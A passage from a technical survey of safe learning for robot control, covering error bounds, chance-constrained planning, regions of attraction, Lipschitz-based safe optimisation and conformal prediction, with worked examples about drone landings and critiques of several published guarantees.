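*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by planning inside a *trusted domain*, a region around the training data where the model's one-step error is bounded. Every planned state stays at least that bound away from the edge, so the real system can't leave the domain. The guarantee requires at least as many control inputs as state variables, so it doesn't cover a vertical landing, which has two state variables, height and speed, but only one input.

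A single error bound for all states must cover the largest error anywhere. Because the model is very inaccurate far from the data, a tube based on that bound can be too wide for any plan to pass. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) lets the bound vary from place to place and steers plans towards regions where the controller can follow them closely. Liu and colleagues partly avoid the problem by calculating a separate bound for each candidate.

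### How errors grow over a horizon

Many planners predict the motion in steps, so the error in one prediction carries over into the next. If each step multiplies the existing error by a and adds a new error of at most δ, the total after N steps is at most

δ(a^N − 1)/(a − 1)

If each step multiplies the existing error by a = 1.2 and adds a one-step error of 0.01, the total error is about 1.9 after 20 steps and 73 after 40. If feedback shrinks the existing error, so that a = 0.8, the total is about 0.05 at both points. Knuth and colleagues note that planners based on Gaussian processes can't look far ahead without a known feedback controller, because the predicted uncertainty grows without limit.

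The total error also depends on how the errors at different steps are related. Suppose a = 1 and each of 20 steps adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of 0.045. If they all come from the same wrong parameter and push in the same direction, the total has a standard deviation of 0.2.

However, a worst-case bound that treats each step separately can be too cautious. A robot that is heavier than expected speeds up too little but also slows down too little, so the two errors in its speed can cancel. A bound that allows the robot to be heavy while speeding up and light while braking adds the errors instead.

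### Planning with a permitted risk

Nakka and colleagues, whose spacecraft simulations showed how many collisions robust regression prevented, plan with *chance constraints*, which allow a small probability of breaking each limit. They treat the unknown force as its predicted mean plus random noise, with the size of the noise set by the predicted variance. The planner then calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the state along the path. For an obstacle boundary aᵀx + b ≤ 0 and a permitted risk p, it requires

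aᵀμ + b + √((1 − p)/p) · √(aᵀΣa) ≤ 0

The last square root is the standard deviation in the direction of the obstacle. At the 5% risk used in the simulations, its multiplier is the 4.4 given earlier, whereas a normal distribution would need only 1.6. The larger multiplier works for every distribution with the same mean and covariance, so it protects against a wrong guess about the distribution's shape, but not against a wrong mean or variance.

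The cost function can reward saving fuel or visiting states where the predicted variance is high. After solving the problem, the algorithm draws one trajectory at random from the planned distribution, and the robot follows it using a feedback controller. In the first rounds, the variance may be so large that no plan meets the safety constraints. The robot then has to collect data in a small safe area first, or the planner has to relax the requirement that the trajectory reach the goal.

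For tracking, Nakka and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance from the plan is eventually at most a constant times

(c₁ + c₂ + c₃) r / (α − 1)

Here c₁ bounds the squared model error, c₂ bounds the predicted variance, and α is the rate at which feedback shrinks deviations. The factor r is the largest ratio of the planned state's density at a later time to its density at the start. The term c₃ bounds how much the unknown force can differ between the planned and the actual state, which is needed because only the planned path is checked. The algorithm assumes c₃ and doesn't measure it.

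This deviation uses up the margin in the chance constraint. The theorem that compares the deviation with the margin contains a mistake. It counts the total standard deviation across all directions as margin, although only the part towards the obstacle helps. The proof applies an inequality in the wrong direction. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.05 m towards a wall and 0.3 m along it, the real margin is 0.22 m, but the published formula gives 1.33 m. Using only the standard deviation towards the wall corrects this step.

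The simulated plans lasted 40 seconds, so even a small uncertainty about the force had time to grow. Over 15 rounds, the model's predicted variance fell from 0.01 to 0.003. For the information-seeking plan, the variance of the final state was 104 in the first round and still 61 in the last.

Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *On the Problem of Reformulating Systems with Uncertain Dynamics*, object to replacing a fixed unknown with noise, and list the method of Nakka and colleagues as one of four that do this. Their simplest example is a system that moves at an unknown constant speed θ, drawn once from a standard normal distribution. Its position at time t is θt, which has a standard deviation of t. If independent noise replaces θ, the standard deviation is only √t. After 40 seconds, the standard deviation is 40 with a fixed θ and 6.3 with noise.

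The substitution can also hide instability. In another example, feedback stabilises the system if θ is less than one standard deviation above its mean. With a fixed θ, the system therefore diverges in about 16% of cases, but the version with noise is stable.

The friction in the spacecraft simulation was a fixed unknown of this kind, so the guarantees proved for the noisy model may not apply to it. Plans based on the noisy model may still be safe. Lew and colleagues suggest that this model may sometimes be more cautious, and they conjecture that over long horizons a standard feedback controller may stabilise the system more easily when the unknown is fixed. This seems plausible, since feedback can correct a steady push, but it would need to be proved for a particular system before being used to guarantee safety there.

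### Following every plausible model

A planner can keep the unknown fixed by following each plausible model from the start of the plan to its end. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, do this for a robot that has to carry an unfamiliar payload past obstacles. Before the robot starts, they train a neural network on many versions of the system with different payloads, a form of *meta-learning*. During operation the network's features φ(x,u) stay fixed, and the algorithm only updates the weights θ in

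g(x,u) = θᵀφ(x,u)

where g is one component of the unknown dynamics. Bayesian linear regression gives an estimate θ̄_t and a precision matrix Λ_t, which grows as data come in. (This Λ has nothing to do with the controller gain.) The true weights then lie in the set

(θ − θ̄_t)ᵀ Λ_t (θ − θ̄_t) ≤ β_t²

β_t = σ [√(2 ln(√(det Λ_t / det Λ₀) / δ′)) + √(χ² λ_max(Λ₀) / λ_min(Λ_t))]

Here σ is the noise level, and χ² is the 1 − δ′ quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per weight. With n state variables, δ′ = δ/(2n), and all the sets contain the true weights at every time with probability at least 1 − δ. The ratio of determinants plays the same role as the determinant in the bound for Gaussian processes.

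For each step of a plan, the planner uses the confidence set of weights to compute a *reachable set*, which contains every state the robot could be in at that step. The planner allows for any weights in the confidence set and any permitted disturbance, but assumes the weights stay the same throughout the plan. A plan is safe if all its reachable sets avoid the obstacles and respect the other limits.

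At each stage, the algorithm looks for a safe plan to the goal, and the robot flies it if one exists. Otherwise, the robot flies the safe plan expected to yield the most information and returns to a region where a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely. The algorithm then updates the weights and searches again.

The robot stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ throughout a mission of any length, because safety depends only on the true weights staying in their confidence sets. If an obstacle blocks every route to the goal, the guarantee still holds and the robot keeps exploring. The proof assumes that the starting region is safe, that some choice of weights reproduces the real system exactly, and that the initial uncertainty is large enough.

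Calculating the reachable sets exactly is too hard, so the algorithm simulates up to 2,500 sampled combinations of weights and disturbances and takes the smallest convex region that contains the results. This region can miss the most extreme trajectories, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the algorithm, although the region approaches the true one as the number of samples grows.

Lew and colleagues tested the method in 250 simulated runs for each setting. A free-floating robot had to carry a payload to a goal. Their combined mass was between 25 and 60 kg, and the centre of mass was unknown. A run succeeded only if the robot reached the goal and met every constraint. The main method used 1,000 samples for the reachable sets in low-noise runs and 2,500 in high-noise runs.

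| Method | Avoided obstacles, low noise | Success, low noise | Avoided obstacles, high noise | Success, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted failure rate δ = 0.1 | 97.6% | 93.2% | 92.4% | 90.0% |
| δ = 0.5 | 94.8% | 93.2% | 87.6% | 82.8% |
| Generic features, δ = 0.1 | 84.0% | 59.6% | 84.0% | 54.4% |
| Average model only | 39.6% | 19.6% | 58.8% | 37.2% |

Planning as if the average model were correct failed in most runs. The version with generic features used the same planner without the pretrained network. Its results show how much the guarantee depends on the assumption that the features can represent the real system.

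The main method met its 90% target, but only barely when the noise was high, where the statistical margin was 3.7 percentage points. With low noise, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.5 did not change the success rate. Lew and colleagues suspect that the sampled reachable sets, rather than the confidence sets, caused most of those failures.

The algorithm was also tested on a real robot that floats on air bearings over a granite table. The robot weighs about 16 kg, and each of its eight thrusters produces at most 0.4 newtons. In one test, the robot first used almost no thrust, which revealed the table's tilt. It then learned about its mass and inertia from two stronger manoeuvres before reaching the goal without breaking a constraint. With a planner that used only the average model, the robot hit obstacles even though it had a feedback controller.

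Sometimes the planner found no route to the goal, either because noisy measurements or differences from the simulated training data led the model to learn the wrong weights, or because the gas tanks ran low. The robot failed safely in these cases, continuing to explore inside its safe starting region. Learning the right weights would be harder for a fast-landing drone, because its pretraining would again require realistic data on ground effect.

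### Growing a region where the system can recover

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defines a state as safe if the current controller can bring the system from there back to a target, such as an upright pendulum. The set of these states is called the *region of attraction*. This method doesn't need to predict a whole trajectory.

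A Lyapunov function v(x) is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If one step of the controller lowers v at every state where v is at most c, the system can't leave that set and eventually reaches the target. Checking this condition requires only one-step predictions, because the same argument applies again at the next state, so model errors don't accumulate over a horizon. If safety also requires limits on position or speed, c must be small enough that every state in the set satisfies them.

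With a learned model, the next state is uncertain, so the check uses the highest value v might take:

v(μ(x)) + L_v β σ(x) < v(x) − L_Δ τ

The model predicts the next state μ(x) with standard deviation σ(x), and L_v is the steepest slope of v. A computer can't test infinitely many states, so it tests a grid in which every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. The last term accounts for the states between grid points, and L_Δ combines the steepest slopes of v, the dynamics and the controller.

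For example, suppose a controller moves the state from x to 0.8x, plus or minus the model error, and v(x) = |x|. If we ignore the grid, the check passes when the error is below 0.2|x|. Suppose the error bound is 0.05 up to x = 1 and then rises by 0.5 per unit. The check then passes between x = 0.25 and x = 1.5. Measurements near 1.5 would reduce the error bound there and extend the region. The check fails close to the target because v is already near zero and can barely decrease, so the initial controller must already be safe in that area.

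The algorithm improves the controller, finds the largest region that passes, and chooses the most uncertain state and action whose outcome should still lie inside it. It then measures that outcome, updates a Gaussian process, and repeats. The current controller serves as a backup if the system gets close to the edge of the region. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that with high probability the system never leaves the true region of attraction. They also prove that after finitely many measurements, the algorithm certifies at least as much as a learner that knew the outcome of every safe action to within a chosen accuracy. This second result assumes that the system can reach any state in the region to take a measurement there.

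A simplified version of the algorithm was tested on a simulated inverted pendulum. The motor was too weak to recover beyond a certain angle, and the initial model had too low a mass and no friction. The algorithm started with a controller that worked in a small region and trained a neural network to replace it. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell.

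The simplified version fixed β at 2, because the value required by the proof made learning slow. The check then has a high probability of being right at each individual state, but not at every state at once. Berkenkamp and colleagues also gave up the guarantee that the algorithm explores as far as possible.

The grid is a more basic obstacle. With 100 values per state variable, a pendulum needs 10,000 points, but a quadrotor with 12 state variables would need 10²⁴. No computer could test that many points, even though the system can keep using its last certified controller while the check runs. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest making the grid finer only where necessary.

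## Error bounds from limits on how fast the system can change

The grid check for the region of attraction used limits on slopes to cover the states between grid points. An engineer can also build an error bound from such a limit, without a kernel or a density ratio. Suppose the force on a drone cannot physically change by more than 3 newtons when its speed changes by 1 m/s. After measuring the force at one speed, the engineer can then bound it at every nearby speed.

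### The interval around one measurement

A function f has a *Lipschitz constant* L if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for every pair of inputs, where d is the distance between them. In other words, f is nowhere steeper than L.

Now suppose an engineer measures f at x₁ and gets a value y₁, with noise of at most E in either direction. The true value at x₁ lies within E of y₁, and moving a distance d away changes it by at most L · d. Therefore

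y₁ − E − L · d(x, x₁) ≤ f(x) ≤ y₁ + E + L · d(x, x₁)

If f is a safety value that must not fall below a threshold, only the lower limit matters. For example, if the measured value is 2, the noise is at most 0.1 and L is 3, the lower limit at distance d is 1.9 − 3d. With a threshold of 1, the limit stays at or above the threshold up to d = 0.3, so one measurement certifies every input within 0.3 of the measured input as safe.

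Each further measurement gives another interval that must contain f(x). Unlike the standard deviation of a Gaussian process (GP), these intervals depend on the measured values. In the example, two measurements taken 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.5. If they differ by more, L or E must be wrong. An engineer can therefore use data to rule out a Lipschitz constant but not to confirm one, because the function may be steeper somewhere the engineer hasn't measured.

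A limit on the slope is a weaker assumption than a limit on the RKHS norm. With the squared-exponential kernel, a norm limit also limits the slope, but a function with a sharp corner can have a small slope everywhere and an infinite norm. The weaker assumption gives wider intervals. Halfway between two noise-free measurements 0.2 apart, a Lipschitz constant of 2 allows an error of up to 0.2. A GP with a norm limit of 2 and a length scale of 1, which implies the same maximum slope, allows only 0.014. With a single measurement, the error bounds half a unit away are 1 for the Lipschitz constant and 0.94 for the GP, so the stronger assumption gives much narrower intervals only when there are several measurements.

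### Lipschitz-only safe optimisation

SafeOpt also uses a Lipschitz constant, but it subtracts L · d from the GP's lower limit, so a multiplier β that is too small can still make it certify an unsafe setting. Fiedler and colleagues responded with *Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation* (LoSBO), which subtracts from the measurement itself. After measuring y at a setting x, LoSBO adds every setting x′ for which

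y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where h is the safety threshold. The rest of SafeOpt stays the same, and the GP still decides which of the certified settings to test next.

If L and E are valid and the starting settings are safe, LoSBO never tests an unsafe setting. The proof repeats the calculation above after every experiment. This guarantee is deterministic and holds however wrong the GP is, whereas SafeOpt's holds only with high probability. An engineer can therefore adjust β or refit the length scale mid-run, which would undermine SafeOpt's guarantee, and a poor choice only makes the search take longer.

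Measurement noise can cause false alarms when a setting's true value is just above the threshold. The setting is safe, but its measured value may fall below the threshold and trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice the real noise limit, so that the measured values stay above the threshold too. In the worked example, this shrinks the certified distance from 0.3 to 0.27.

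Tested in the same way as the SafeOpt versions, with 20 experiments per run, LoSBO made no unsafe queries. It failed to start exploring in 0.018% of runs, compared with about 30% for Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct norm. Its final performance was 90.9%, better than every SafeOpt version's.

The absence of unsafe queries is weak evidence about safety on real machines. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from each true function on a fine grid, added 10%, and kept the noise within a known limit, so the theorem already ruled out failures. The performance results are more informative because Real-β-SafeOpt received the same Lipschitz constant. LoSBO performed better than Real-β-SafeOpt while using an overconfident GP with β = 2. That value had led SafeOpt into unsafe queries, but in LoSBO it affected only the choice among settings that were already certified. LoSBO also seemed to lose less performance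 than Real-β-SafeOpt when the GP's length scale was four times too long.

SafeOpt's proof that exploration eventually reaches the best safely reachable setting does not apply to LoSBO. The proof needs the certified set to grow as the GP becomes more certain, but LoSBO's certified set does not depend on the GP's certainty. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores some functions badly, although they encountered none in their experiments.

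The simple rule also helps with larger problems. The certified set is a collection of balls, one around each tested setting, with radius (y − E − h)/L, so a computer can search each ball separately, without a grid. This variant, which Fiedler and colleagues call LoS-GP-UCB, has the same safety guarantee.

### Is a slope easier to know than a norm?

Fiedler and colleagues argue that safety should rest only on assumptions that an engineer can interpret and check, and that the RKHS norm is not one of them. Control engineers have worked with limits on slopes and noise for decades. In their 2025 paper, Fiedler and colleagues add that the slope limit can come from physical knowledge or accurate simulations, and that practitioners must judge case by case whether it is reliable.

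The argument is convincing for a physical quantity such as a force, because an engineer can justify the limit on its slope. If air resistance is cv² and c is at most 0.5, the slope is 2cv, so it can't exceed 3 newtons per m/s at speeds up to 3 m/s.

It is weaker for controller tuning, the main use of SafeOpt. There f is the score of a whole experiment as a function of the controller's settings, and no physical law gives its slope directly. One score that Fiedler and colleagues mention is the total cost of running a controller indefinitely. If the earlier system, which multiplies its state by a at every step, starts at 1 and the cost is the sum of its squared states, the total is 1/(1 − a²). The slope of this cost is about 50 at a = 0.9 and 5,000 at a = 0.99, and it grows without limit as the system approaches instability, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists. An engineer can avoid this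 by capping the score just beyond the safety threshold, since it doesn't matter how bad an unsafe setting is. With a cap at a cost of 10, the slope is at most about 190, but calculating that bound requires knowing how the system behaves near its limit.

Fiedler and colleagues themselves rule out estimating the constant from data where safety is critical, because the estimate needs measurements that must already be safe. The steepest slope among safe measurements may also be far below the true constant. A fast landing has no accurate simulator, so the constant can't come from simulation either.

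The remaining option is to assume a large constant and accept slow progress. Doubling L halves the radius of every ball. On a grid with spacing 0.2, the worked example certifies the tested setting's nearest neighbours when L = 3. When L = 6, the radius is 0.15, so no new setting qualifies and exploration stops.

Without a grid, setting L too high makes the steps very short. Suppose the safety value falls with a slope of 3 and there is no noise. With L = 3, one measurement is enough to certify everything up to the threshold. With L = 6, each experiment can use up only half of the remaining margin, and with L = 30 only a tenth. The problem gets worse with more dimensions, because covering a region with balls half as wide takes roughly 2ⁿ times as many balls in n dimensions, or about 4,000 times as many for a quadrotor, whose state has 12 numbers.

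A constant that is too small can still cause a crash. LoSBO's advantage over SafeOpt is that people who know the machine have a chance of noticing the mistake beforehand.

### Keeping every model that fits the data

The Lipschitz interval is a simple case of *set-membership learning*. The learner keeps every model that agrees with the data and the initial assumptions, and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. In the Lipschitz case, these models are all the functions that are nowhere steeper than L and pass within E of each measurement.

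*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a system x_{t+1} = f(x_t), which has no control input or a fixed controller. The learner chooses a starting state, watches the system for T steps, discards every model that doesn't match the observed states, and chooses again. A starting state counts as safe only if every remaining model keeps the system in the safety set for all T steps.

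The simplest version is a linear system, x_{t+1} = Ax_t, observed for one step at a time without noise. The matrix A is unknown, but the engineer begins with linear limits on its entries. Checking a starting state means finding the permitted matrix that pushes the next state furthest towards each boundary of the safety set. If the set has flat sides, each search is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Ahmadi and colleagues use duality to turn the search for the worst matrix into an equivalent minimisation, so that a single linear program can both find the safe starting state that minimises a given objective and check that it is safe.

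With n state variables, the algorithm needs at most n measurements, because n linearly independent states determine A. If A is still unknown and no safe state would add information, then no method can learn A safely.

In one of their examples, two state variables must both stay between 1 and 3. The engineer knows that the diagonal entries of A lie between 1 and 2 and the off-diagonal entries between 0 and 1. The largest permitted matrix sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂), so the only safe starting state is (1, 1). Suppose the system moves from there to (1, 2). The entries in the top row add up to 1, so they must be 1 and 0, and those in the bottom row add up to 2.

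This makes new states safe. From (2, 1), the next state is (2, 2 + a), where a is the bottom-left entry of the matrix. Since a is at most 1, the system stays within its limits. If the system lands on (2, 3), the learner can tell that a = 1 and knows the whole matrix. A plan fixed in advance would have to use (1, 1) every time and could never find a. Safe learning is therefore sometimes possible only if the learner uses each result to choose the next experiment.

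Safe states are harder to compute for longer horizons. For two steps, Ahmadi and colleagues assume that the initial set of matrices is an ellipsoid and find the safe states with a semidefinite program, which extends linear programming to constraints on matrices. Each trajectory gives two transitions, so about n/2 trajectories are enough to learn almost every A. An exception is a system that never moves, since its second transition repeats the first. Ahmadi and colleagues don't expect an exact and efficient method for three or more steps.

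If the system must stay safe forever, checking a single starting state is NP-hard even when A is known, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore certify a smaller set of states. For each remaining model, they look for an ellipsoid inside the safety set that contains the starting state and that the system can't leave under that model. One trajectory is then usually enough to learn A.

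An unlimited horizon also requires much more prior knowledge. Suppose a single state variable must stay between −1 and 1, and each step multiplies it by an unknown number between 0.5 and 1.1. For one step, any starting value up to 0.91 in magnitude is safe, and one measurement is enough to determine the number. For ten steps, the limit is 0.39. For an unlimited horizon, only 0 is safe, and starting there gives no information about the number. The method for unlimited horizons therefore assumes that every candidate model is stable. The one-step method avoids this assumption, but somebody has to stop the system after each step and put it in a new state, which is not possible with a falling drone.

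Exact recovery also depends on exact measurements. When the measurements have bounded noise, a linear program still finds all the states that are safe for one step, but several matrices may fit the data, no matter how many measurements there are. Ahmadi and colleagues extend some of the results to systems with a nonlinear part whose growth has a known limit.

### A linear system with random noise

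Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so a measurement never rules out a model completely. Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, deal with this by keeping the models that are close enough to the best fit. Their motivation was the cooling of Google's data centres, where air temperatures have to stay below a limit. The system is

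x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + noise

and the learner fits A and B by least squares. It then keeps every pair of matrices within a distance ε of the estimate, where ε is large enough to include the true pair with, say, 95% probability. With n measurements, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The safe starting point is a single action, such as running the fans and the cooling water at a high level. The algorithm looks for the largest ball of actions around this point such that *any* sequence of T actions from it is safe for every remaining model. The learner explores with random actions from the ball and refits the model, and the ball grows.

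The algorithm checks whole sequences because failure can already be unavoidable from a permitted state, as with the drone falling fast just above the ground. Lu and colleagues show that this can happen even when the learner knows the exact matrices of a noise-free linear system with two state variables.

The check is the method's weak point because it requires finding the worst model and the worst sequence of actions together, which is a difficult optimisation problem. A strict upper bound turned out to be too loose to use, so the algorithm searches for a combination that breaks the limit and accepts the ball if it finds none. This search can miss the worst case, so it doesn't prove that the ball is safe. Ahmadi and colleagues criticise the lack of an optimality guarantee, and add that the method needs a separate check for every time step and so can't handle an infinite horizon.

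Lu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cooling unit with five state variables and two inputs, over trajectories of 20 steps. They required safety only for the expected temperature. Exploration could begin only with a very accurate model, because any error above about 2.15% left only the starting action available. Repeating that action reveals little about the effect of others. The search also assumes that a small ball of actions around the starting action is safe, although the method is supposed to need only one safe action.

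Exploration went faster when the algorithm built several balls around different safe actions. After 20,000 measurements, or about a week at one every 30 seconds, the guaranteed bound on the model error was 1.1% with several balls and 1.5% with one. The true error with several balls was 0.2%, so the bound was about five times the true error.

### The least information that prevents a violation

A controller can also stay safe without learning the whole model. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, ask how little it needs to know. Their system moves in continuous time according to

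ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

The drift f is what the system does by itself, and the engineer knows only that it is continuous and finite. The effect of the input, g, is at least partly known. A function φ is positive inside the safety set and zero on its boundary.

Ray and colleagues prove that knowing only the current state is not enough to guarantee that the system stays in the safe set. Suppose the system is on the boundary. For any input u the controller picks, the drift could be f(x) = −∇φ(x) − g(x)u, which cancels the effect of u and pushes the state outwards. φ then falls at a rate of ‖∇φ(x)‖², so the system leaves the set immediately. The controller can't rule out this drift because the proof assumes that nothing is known about f. If the engineer knew an upper limit on the drift, a controller with strong enough inputs could overpower it without any data.

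They also prove that any stretch of recent history, however short, is enough. The velocity just before the present was the drift plus the known effect of the last input, so the controller can subtract that effect from the velocity to find the drift. In their one-dimensional example, the drift is 1.5x and the state must stay between −0.2 and 0.2. Near x = 0.2, an input of −0.2 gives an outward velocity of 0.1. The controller infers a drift of 0.3 and changes the input to −0.4, which moves the state inwards at 0.1. The controller learns only the drift at the current state, so the amount of data it needs doesn't grow with the number of state variables.

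This result rests on strong assumptions: there is no noise, the controller reacts instantly, and its inputs have no fixed size limit. Like the guarantee of Knuth and colleagues, it also needs at least as many independent inputs as state variables, so it doesn't cover a vertical landing. It also doesn't cover the main learning experiment of Ray and colleagues, which simulates a turning vehicle with four state variables and one steering input. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why their method kept the vehicle safe throughout training when two standard learning methods broke the limits.

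Noise is a particular problem when the history is short. If a position sensor can be wrong by 1 mm, a velocity calculated from two readings 10 ms apart can be wrong by 0.2 m/s, and halving the interval doubles the error. Ray and colleagues leave noisy systems and controllers that act at separate moments to future work. Digital controllers do act at separate moments, and the engineer again needs a Lipschitz constant to bound how much the drift can change between them.

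## Setting the safety margin from observed errors

Every error bound so far has depended on an assumption about the unknown force, such as a kernel, a base distribution or a maximum slope. *Conformal prediction* sets the margin from errors the model has already made, so it works with any model and any kind of noise. It assumes instead that the next error will be like the earlier ones, and a drone that lands faster every time breaks this assumption.

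### How conformal prediction works

Suppose an engineer has a model that predicts the drone's height during a landing. The engineer flies 19 more landings, keeps them out of the training data, and computes a *nonconformity score* for each, which is larger when the prediction is worse. Here the score is the largest gap between the predicted and actual height at any time during the landing.

To find a margin that the next flight exceeds with a probability of at most α, the engineer sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

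⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 19 and α = 0.1, this is the 18th. If the 18th-smallest score is 12 cm, the next landing stays within 12 cm of its prediction with a probability of at least 90%.

The proof assumes only that the 20 flights are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to have happened in any order. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It has an 18 in 20 chance of being one of the 18 smallest, and in that case it can't exceed the 18th-smallest of the other 19. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, though a bad model gives large scores and therefore a wide margin.

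With only eight flights, the formula would set the margin to the ninth-smallest of eight scores, so no finite margin exists. A finite margin requires at least 9 flights for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01. Each score is the largest gap in a whole flight, so the guarantee covers the whole trajectory, but each flight counts as only one observation.

The 90% is also an average over the sets of calibration flights the engineer might have collected. With nine flights, the margin is the largest score, and there is a 13% chance that later flights would exceed it more than 20% of the time. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version that subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/2n) from α before choosing the score. The failure rate is then at most the original α with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data.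 For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this version requires at least 150 flights.

Exploration breaks exchangeability because the drone calibrates on slow landings and then makes a faster one. The guarantee can then fail badly, as it did in a simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues in which a car has to pass a pedestrian who moves away from it. The car's plan depends on the margin around the pedestrian's predicted path, and the pedestrian's actual path depends on the car's plan. After each episode, one version of the planner recalibrated the margin using 1,000 runs of the current plan, then applied it to the next plan. In the early episodes, the pedestrian almost never stayed within a margin that should have contained them 90% of the time.

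### Weighting by density ratios

If the engineer knows how the distribution of states will change, they can give more weight to calibration scores from states that the new trajectory visits more often. *Conformal Policy Control* traces this method to 2019 work by Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues. Each score's weight is the density of its state under the new distribution divided by its density under the calibration distribution. The new state also gets a weight, and the method treats its score as infinite because it is not yet known. The margin is the smallest value for which the scores above it, including the infinite one, carry at most a fraction α of the total weight.

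In the earlier example with normal distributions, the ratio at the proposed mean was 1.6, 7.4 and 90 for shifts of one, two and three standard deviations. The calibration weights average 1, so with α = 0.1 a finite margin requires about 15, 67 and 810 calibration states, respectively.

This guarantee covers one new draw from a target distribution that the engineer fixed beforehand. It can cover a whole trajectory if each trajectory counts as one draw, but then the ratios for its steps are multiplied together. If a new controller makes each of 100 inputs 1.1 times as likely as the old controller did, the ratio for the trajectory is almost 14,000.

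### Adjusting the threshold online

Adaptive conformal prediction doesn't try to predict the shift. It widens the margin after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success:

α_{k+1} = α_k + η(α − e_k)

Here α is the target miss rate, α_k is the rate used to choose the margin at step k, and η is a step size. The error e_k is 1 if the latest score exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise.

With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss lowers α_k by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005. When α_k is zero or less, the margin is infinite and a miss is impossible, so α_k can't fall below −0.045. Summing the updates over 1,000 steps from α_1 = 0.1 therefore gives at most 102 misses, however the data change. But the first three steps can all be misses, since α_k is still positive after two misses. The guarantee covers only the long-run average and doesn't bound the probability of a miss at any particular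 step.

Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, built this update into a safe learning method. Their robot learns the unknown part of its dynamics over many episodes, and a safety filter checks each action. As in the humanoid experiments, a function h is positive in safe states. The filter permits an action u in state x only if

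h(predicted next state) − (1 − γ)h(x) ≥ S

where S is the conformal margin and γ sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. For example, if h is now 0.2, γ is 0.5 and S is 0.03, the predicted next value must be at least 0.13. After the step, the robot compares the predicted left side with the actual one, and the difference becomes the next score.

The method sets the margin from errors measured directly in the safety constraint, so it doesn't need a model that estimates its own uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues tested it with a Gaussian process and two cheaper approximations, in 10 learning runs of 50 episodes each. With all three models, a simulated robot never hit a circular obstacle of radius 0.6, though it came within about 0.01 of it. A simulated pendulum also stayed in its safety set. The robot did collide when the same filter was used without the conformal margin. The method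 needs a safe data set before the first episode, because its initial guess about the dynamics might otherwise be too far off.

The published theorem states that each step meets its constraint with probability 1 − α. However, its proof uses the ordinary conformal formula, which assumes independent scores from one distribution, and the method includes the adaptive update because that assumption fails. Even if the theorem held, α = 0.05 would allow an average of 15 misses in an episode of 300 steps. But a miss doesn't necessarily mean a collision. In the example, a large enough miss would let h fall from 0.2 to slightly below 0.1, which is still safe. This reserve probably explains the good results better than the theorem does.

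### Weights for a learner that chooses its own data

Under feedback covariate shift, earlier results influence which action comes next, so a fixed density ratio isn't enough. Fannjiang and colleagues' method handles one round of this feedback, and Prinster and colleagues' 2024 method handles many. Both compute the probability that each observation came last, given the set of observations but not their order.

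Suppose a drone makes one slow and one fast landing. Its first landing is slow with probability 0.9. After a slow landing it chooses a fast one with probability 0.6, and after a fast landing it chooses a slow one with probability 0.2. The probability of slow then fast is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and that of fast then slow is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Given one landing of each kind, the probability that the fast one came last is therefore 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.02) ≈ 0.96. The fast landing gets a weight of 0.96 and the slow one 0.04, so a slow calibration landing provides very little information about the next landing.

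The guarantee covers the next observation in each round, averaged over everything that might have happened before. Calculating the weights exactly requires summing over every possible order of the observations, and 21 observations have about 5 × 10¹⁹ possible orders. The weights also assume that the policy for the next action is already settled, so the guarantee no longer applies if an engineer calculates margins for several policies and then picks one because its margin looks good.

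### Conformal Policy Control

*Conformal Policy Control* makes this choice of policy part of the calibration. Anqi Liu, who led the 2019 work on robust regression, is a co-author. A policy here gives each action a probability, and each action has a loss between 0 and B, for example 1 if it breaks a constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The user sets a limit α on the expected loss. The method starts from a safe policy π₀, whose true expected loss is at most α, and an optimised policy π_t, which may be unsafe and may come from any kind of training. It combines them as

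π^(β)(a) ∝ min(π_t(a), β π₀(a))

where ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. This β is a limit on the likelihood ratio π_t/π₀ and has nothing to do with the confidence multiplier. Before rescaling, no action can be more than β times as likely as under the safe policy.

Suppose a drone can land slowly, at medium speed or fast. The safe policy chooses these landings with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the optimised policy chooses them with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%.

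| β | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 12 | 10% | 30% | 60% |

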